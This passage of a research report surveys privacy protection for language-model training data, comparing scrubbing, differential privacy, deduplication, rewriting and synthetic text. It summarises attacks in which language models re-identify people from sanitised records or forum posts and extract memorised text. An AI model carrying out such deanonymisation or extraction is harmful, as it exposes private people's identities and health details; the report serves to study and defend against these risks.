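2. Few people share all three. A small town may have two or three farriers, and probably only one whose stables burned in March.
3. Other sources connect the same facts with a name. A neighbour may remember the fire, or a local newspaper may have reported it.
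4. A reader who matches the passage to such a source learns the farrier's name, and can then connect her with the antidepressants.

Census data support the second step. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate in 2000 that 87% of people in the United States probably had a unique combination of gender, birth date and five-digit postcode. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* put the figure at 63%, using the 2000 census. The range that Lukas and colleagues cite comes from these two studies.

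A simple calculation shows why the figures are so high. Two genders and 80 years of birth dates give 58,400 combinations. If 10,000 people lived in a postcode area and were spread evenly over those combinations, about 84% of them would have a combination that nobody else there had. Fewer people are unique in larger areas, and Sweeney's estimate fell to 53% when the town replaced the postcode and to 18% when the county did.

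Web pages rarely give a full birth date and a postcode together, so these percentages do not measure the risk in a web corpus. The third step also fails for some passages, because there may be no one who has a matching source.

A scrubber could mask the job, the town and the fire as well, but the passage would then report only that somebody began taking antidepressants. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that free text in general has this problem, because whether a detail is private depends on context that the text may not contain. A sanitiser therefore either leaves too much or removes nearly everything. The paper accepts that removing specified details reduces the risk by some unknown amount, but objects to the claim that sanitised text preserves privacy.

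### Experiments on sanitised text

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured what an acquaintance could learn from sanitised records. The attacker knows three facts about a person, taken at random from the original record and reworded. Software searches the sanitised records for the best match, and a language model judges how much of the original record that match reveals. The table shows the results, in per cent, for patient descriptions and chatbot conversations.

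| Treatment | Patients: right record found | Patients: information recoverable | Chats: right record found | Chats: information recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 85 | 97 | 85 |
| Microsoft Azure's PII remover | 79 | 74 | 82 | 74 |
| Sanitising and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 70 | 67 | 74 | 62 |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting by GPT-4o | 54 | 47 | 65 | 54 |

Staab and colleagues designed the method in the last row. A language model tries to infer eight attributes, such as age, occupation and location, and then rewrites the text to prevent those inferences.

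The 74% covers everything in the record, including symptoms and test results that a PII remover is not supposed to touch, so it is not Azure's miss rate. The fair comparison is with the 85% recoverable from untouched text. The patients also come from questions in a US medical licensing exam, which usually describe a case without naming anyone, so the tool had little to remove. The attacker's three facts came from the record itself, which makes matching easier than it would be with gossip or a social media post.

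Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, set a harder task, in which the attacker doesn't know whom to look for. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal links, but kept employers, interests and other background. A second model with web search then tried to identify the user. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

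People who link their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide their identity, so 67% is probably too high for users in general. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the success rate was between 25% and 52%.

The researchers also attacked Anthropic's published, partly redacted interviews with scientists. They judged that the model correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. An earlier attack by another researcher had identified 6 of 24 from the same collection, a similar rate. Neither count is certain, because nobody has a list of the scientists' real identities to check against.

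In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues had already studied how language models infer personal attributes from text. Lermen and colleagues agree with them that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is the cost.

The Hacker News attack used each user's whole posting history. Replacing every username with the same placeholder makes it harder to collect one person's posts from a corpus, so it should give some protection against this kind of attack. Consistent pseudonyms would give much less because they keep each person's posts linked.

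### Documents and trained models

None of these experiments tested an attack on a model trained on the sanitised text, and Xin and colleagues say that they studied a different threat. Someone who holds the passage about the farrier can read every clue in it, but someone who has only a model trained on it must find a prompt that reproduces the passage, which works only if the model has memorised it. That is unlikely for a page that appears once in a large corpus, since Wei and colleagues could barely detect an invented biography that appeared once among 500 billion tokens.

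This reply is right about the size of the risk, but some risk remains. An attacker who already knows that Ruth Pellmore is the farrier in Ashcombe can ask a model about the farrier in Ashcombe. If the model has memorised the passage, the attacker can learn what it says about her even though her name was removed.

The threat to documents also applies directly when a developer publishes a scrubbed corpus, such as Dolma. The extra harm is small for much of the web, because the original page is still online with the name on it. It is larger for pages their owners have since deleted, and largest for hospital notes and other records that were never public.

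Scrubbing pretraining data does not stop someone from using a language model to identify people. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built relied on reasoning and web search, and a model trained on perfectly scrubbed text could do both.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains, so it does not depend on anyone deciding what counts as personal. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set O of possible results,

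Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

Suppose D includes the passage about the farrier, D′ omits it, and O is the set of models that would answer a certain question about her with "antidepressants". If training on D′ produces such a model one time in 1,000, then with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, training on D produces one at most 7.4 times in 1,000.

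At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each record would change the model, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the sum of the capped changes.

The main limit of differential privacy is that its definition compares datasets that differ in only one record. If k records contain the same fact, removing them all can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε), and the additive allowance grows too. With ε = 2 and five records, that factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

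Lukas and colleagues distinguish *by whom* a text is written from *about whom* it is written. If several people write that Jane Doe has cancer, differential privacy hides whether any one of them contributed to the training text, but the model may still reveal her diagnosis.

Scrubbing and DP therefore have different weaknesses. A regex can remove an email address from all thousand pages that contain it, but it won't remove the farrier's story. DP protects a story that appears once, including any name the detector missed, but gives little protection to an address that appears on a thousand pages, so it complements scrubbing. In the fine-tuning experiment by Lukas and colleagues, only the models trained with DP reduced membership inference to random guessing.

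### A model pretrained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google had also filtered some personal information out of the dataset.

The guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or even a document. The software could draw the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it did so fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so for a short page drawn twice, the limit on the change in probability rises from a factor of 7.4 to about 55. According to Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply a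 fact that many sequences contain.

Google tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It found no memorisation, even allowing for small differences. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

That test drew samples uniformly, so few of them were passages with many copies. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2, which has about twice as many parameters and a similar training recipe, and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. This result is consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for text with many copies. Google has not published VaultGemma's training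 data, so the number of copies it contained is unknown.

The same researchers sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can contact Sarah via email at", and found that two answers matched details of real people. They do not treat this as proof of memorisation. The prompts used common first names, and without a comparison model nobody can tell how many matches would occur by chance.

DP reduced the model's knowledge considerably. The first three rows of the table give benchmark scores from Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write encyclopaedia articles from their titles and measured the percentage of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported.

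| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

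VaultGemma performs at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The two models were equally accurate even on the science articles, which VaultGemma probably trained on and GPT-2 cannot have, because the articles date from after 2020.

Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so DP may not account for the whole gap. But Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma, scored 49.4 and 50.3 on the two sets of articles. Its larger size could explain some of its lead.

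Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to see how often a fact must recur before a model learns it under DP. Without DP, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With DP at an ε of 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. A large model trained with DP probably needs far fewer repetitions. VaultGemma had a stricter ε and still learned some facts, because it averaged the noise over roughly 518,000 sequences at every step.

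Differential privacy treats a private person's phone number the same as an obscure but harmless fact, so a model loses both. Removing contact details with regexes had no measurable effect on general ability in Dolma's tests.

DP also takes more computation. In Li and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on Enron emails, ordinary training took 0.59 seconds per sample, and training with DP took about a fifth longer. Scrubbing with a neural detector took 0.04 seconds per sample, and a developer has to do it only once. The extra computation for DP is greater in pretraining, because it needs very large batches to average out the noise.

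### Deduplication

Removing duplicate documents addresses the weakness in DP by reducing the number of records that contain the same text. It also complements scrubbing, since a name the detector misses then appears in fewer places. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that deduplication can substantially reduce extraction, but also that models can memorise text from approximate copies.

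Deduplication also does not help when different documents contain the same phone number, which may be why it did not reduce leaks in Maricato's study.

If a scrubber inserts different surrogates in each document, identical pages will no longer match, so a developer who finds duplicates by exact matching should remove them before scrubbing.

### Rewriting the training text

A language model can rewrite a document instead of masking parts of it. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a direct comparison of rewriting with scrubbing and DP. They generated 5,000 synthetic patient records and added 100 more, each with an invented drug name, such as "Mabsartinib", at the end of its medication list. Each extra record appeared between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two models on differently treated versions of the data.

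To measure leakage, they gave each model the original record up to the drug's name and had it rank the true name against 6,300 other invented names. The table shows how often the true name came first. For plain rewriting, they told the rewriter to keep every medical fact. For privacy-aware rewriting, they told it to swap any rare detail that could identify the patient for a plausible fictional one. Goldfish is a training method that leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of what the model learns to predict.

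| Treatment | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | gpt-oss, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing with OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 53% | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5 | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5 | 24% | 6% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| DP with ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference because a drug name is not a direct identifier, so the filter left it in. The Qwen model wrote the drug name in 7% of attempts after training on the scrubbed record once, and in 94% after training on it 64 times. This confirms that a model can still reproduce what a scrubber leaves in, at least after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

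The experiment did not measure how often the models leaked names, addresses or social security numbers, the details a scrubber is meant to remove. Plain rewriting would probably do much worse than scrubbing on those. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.5's plain rewrite kept the patient's full name, street address and social security number. The filter removed all three from the same record but left her sex and full birth date, two of the three facts in Sweeney's estimate.

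Privacy-aware rewriting deals with both kinds of detail. It gave the same patient a new name, address and birth date, and removed the invented drug. Models trained on the rewritten data predicted new records nearly as well as models trained on untreated data, while DP reduced prediction quality more. But rewriting has no mathematical guarantee, and it processes each copy separately, so if a record appears 64 times, there are 64 chances that a private detail will be left in.

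Privacy-aware rewriting also changes facts. In the printed example, GPT-5.5 replaced the patient's heart bypass with a different procedure. That may be acceptable in a collection of medical records, where a model needs to learn typical patterns. But on web pages, rare and distinctive details include much of what an encyclopaedia records, and replacing them with fiction would teach a model falsehoods. A rewriter also has to regenerate every document, which takes far more computation than labelling its tokens. For pretraining, rewriting therefore seems best suited to small, sensitive sources, and scrubbing to the rest.

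### Synthetic text

A developer can go further and train a generator on private records, then use only the new records it writes. Xin and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 as the generator. By their measure, an attacker could still recover 48% of the information in the patient descriptions, about as much as after the repeated rewriting by GPT-4o, and 17% of the information in the chatbot conversations. The figure was probably higher for the patient descriptions because the generator had the original exam question and answer as a guide when it wrote each one.

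Training the generator with differential privacy (DP) reduced the 48% to 10%, even at ε = 1,024, which provides almost no formal guarantee. But the new descriptions were useless. A model that read them answered 42% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 44% with no description and 61% with synthetic descriptions generated without DP. The generator was GPT-2, which is old and weak, so a newer model might do better.

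### Methods that train a model not to leak

Developers can also leave personal details in the text and train the model to withhold them. In January 2026, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* compared four mitigations, not including scrubbing, on German hospital records. One was differential privacy (DP). Another, preference training, rewards the model for choosing a masked version of a passage over the original. Unlearning lowers the probability of chosen names after fine-tuning, and regularisation does something similar during it.

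The researchers gave each model the text before a patient's name and counted every output that matched any name in the dataset.

| Llama model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP (ε = 6) | Unlearning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1,940 | 1,604 | 161 | 1,587 | 1,163 |
| 3 billion | 945 | 4,803 | 1,043 | 1,025 | 532 |
| 8 billion | 1,781 | 5,469 | 1,177 | 1,195 | 18 |

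Differential privacy worked best for the smallest model, and preference training worked best for the two larger ones. Regularisation was tested only on the smallest model and backfired, raising the number of names the model completed correctly from 1 to 2,006. Nearly all of these were repeats of the same 17 names.

These counts are hard to interpret because of the matches in the first column. The records were private, so the models could hardly have seen them before fine-tuning, and those matches must be mostly common names that a model would write anyway. A count far below that level, such as the 18 after preference training, suggests that the model has learned to avoid writing names. It may still have memorised names from the records, and later training could make it write them again, as happened with the Enron addresses in Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiments.

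Unlearning, regularisation and preference training also need examples with the names marked. A developer who marks them with an ordinary detector will miss many of the names a scrubber would miss, although the protection can extend to names outside the examples. Preference training is therefore most useful as an extra layer on a model that people reach only through the developer's own service. If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone can train it further, and scrubbing the text beforehand more dependably protects the details that the detector finds.
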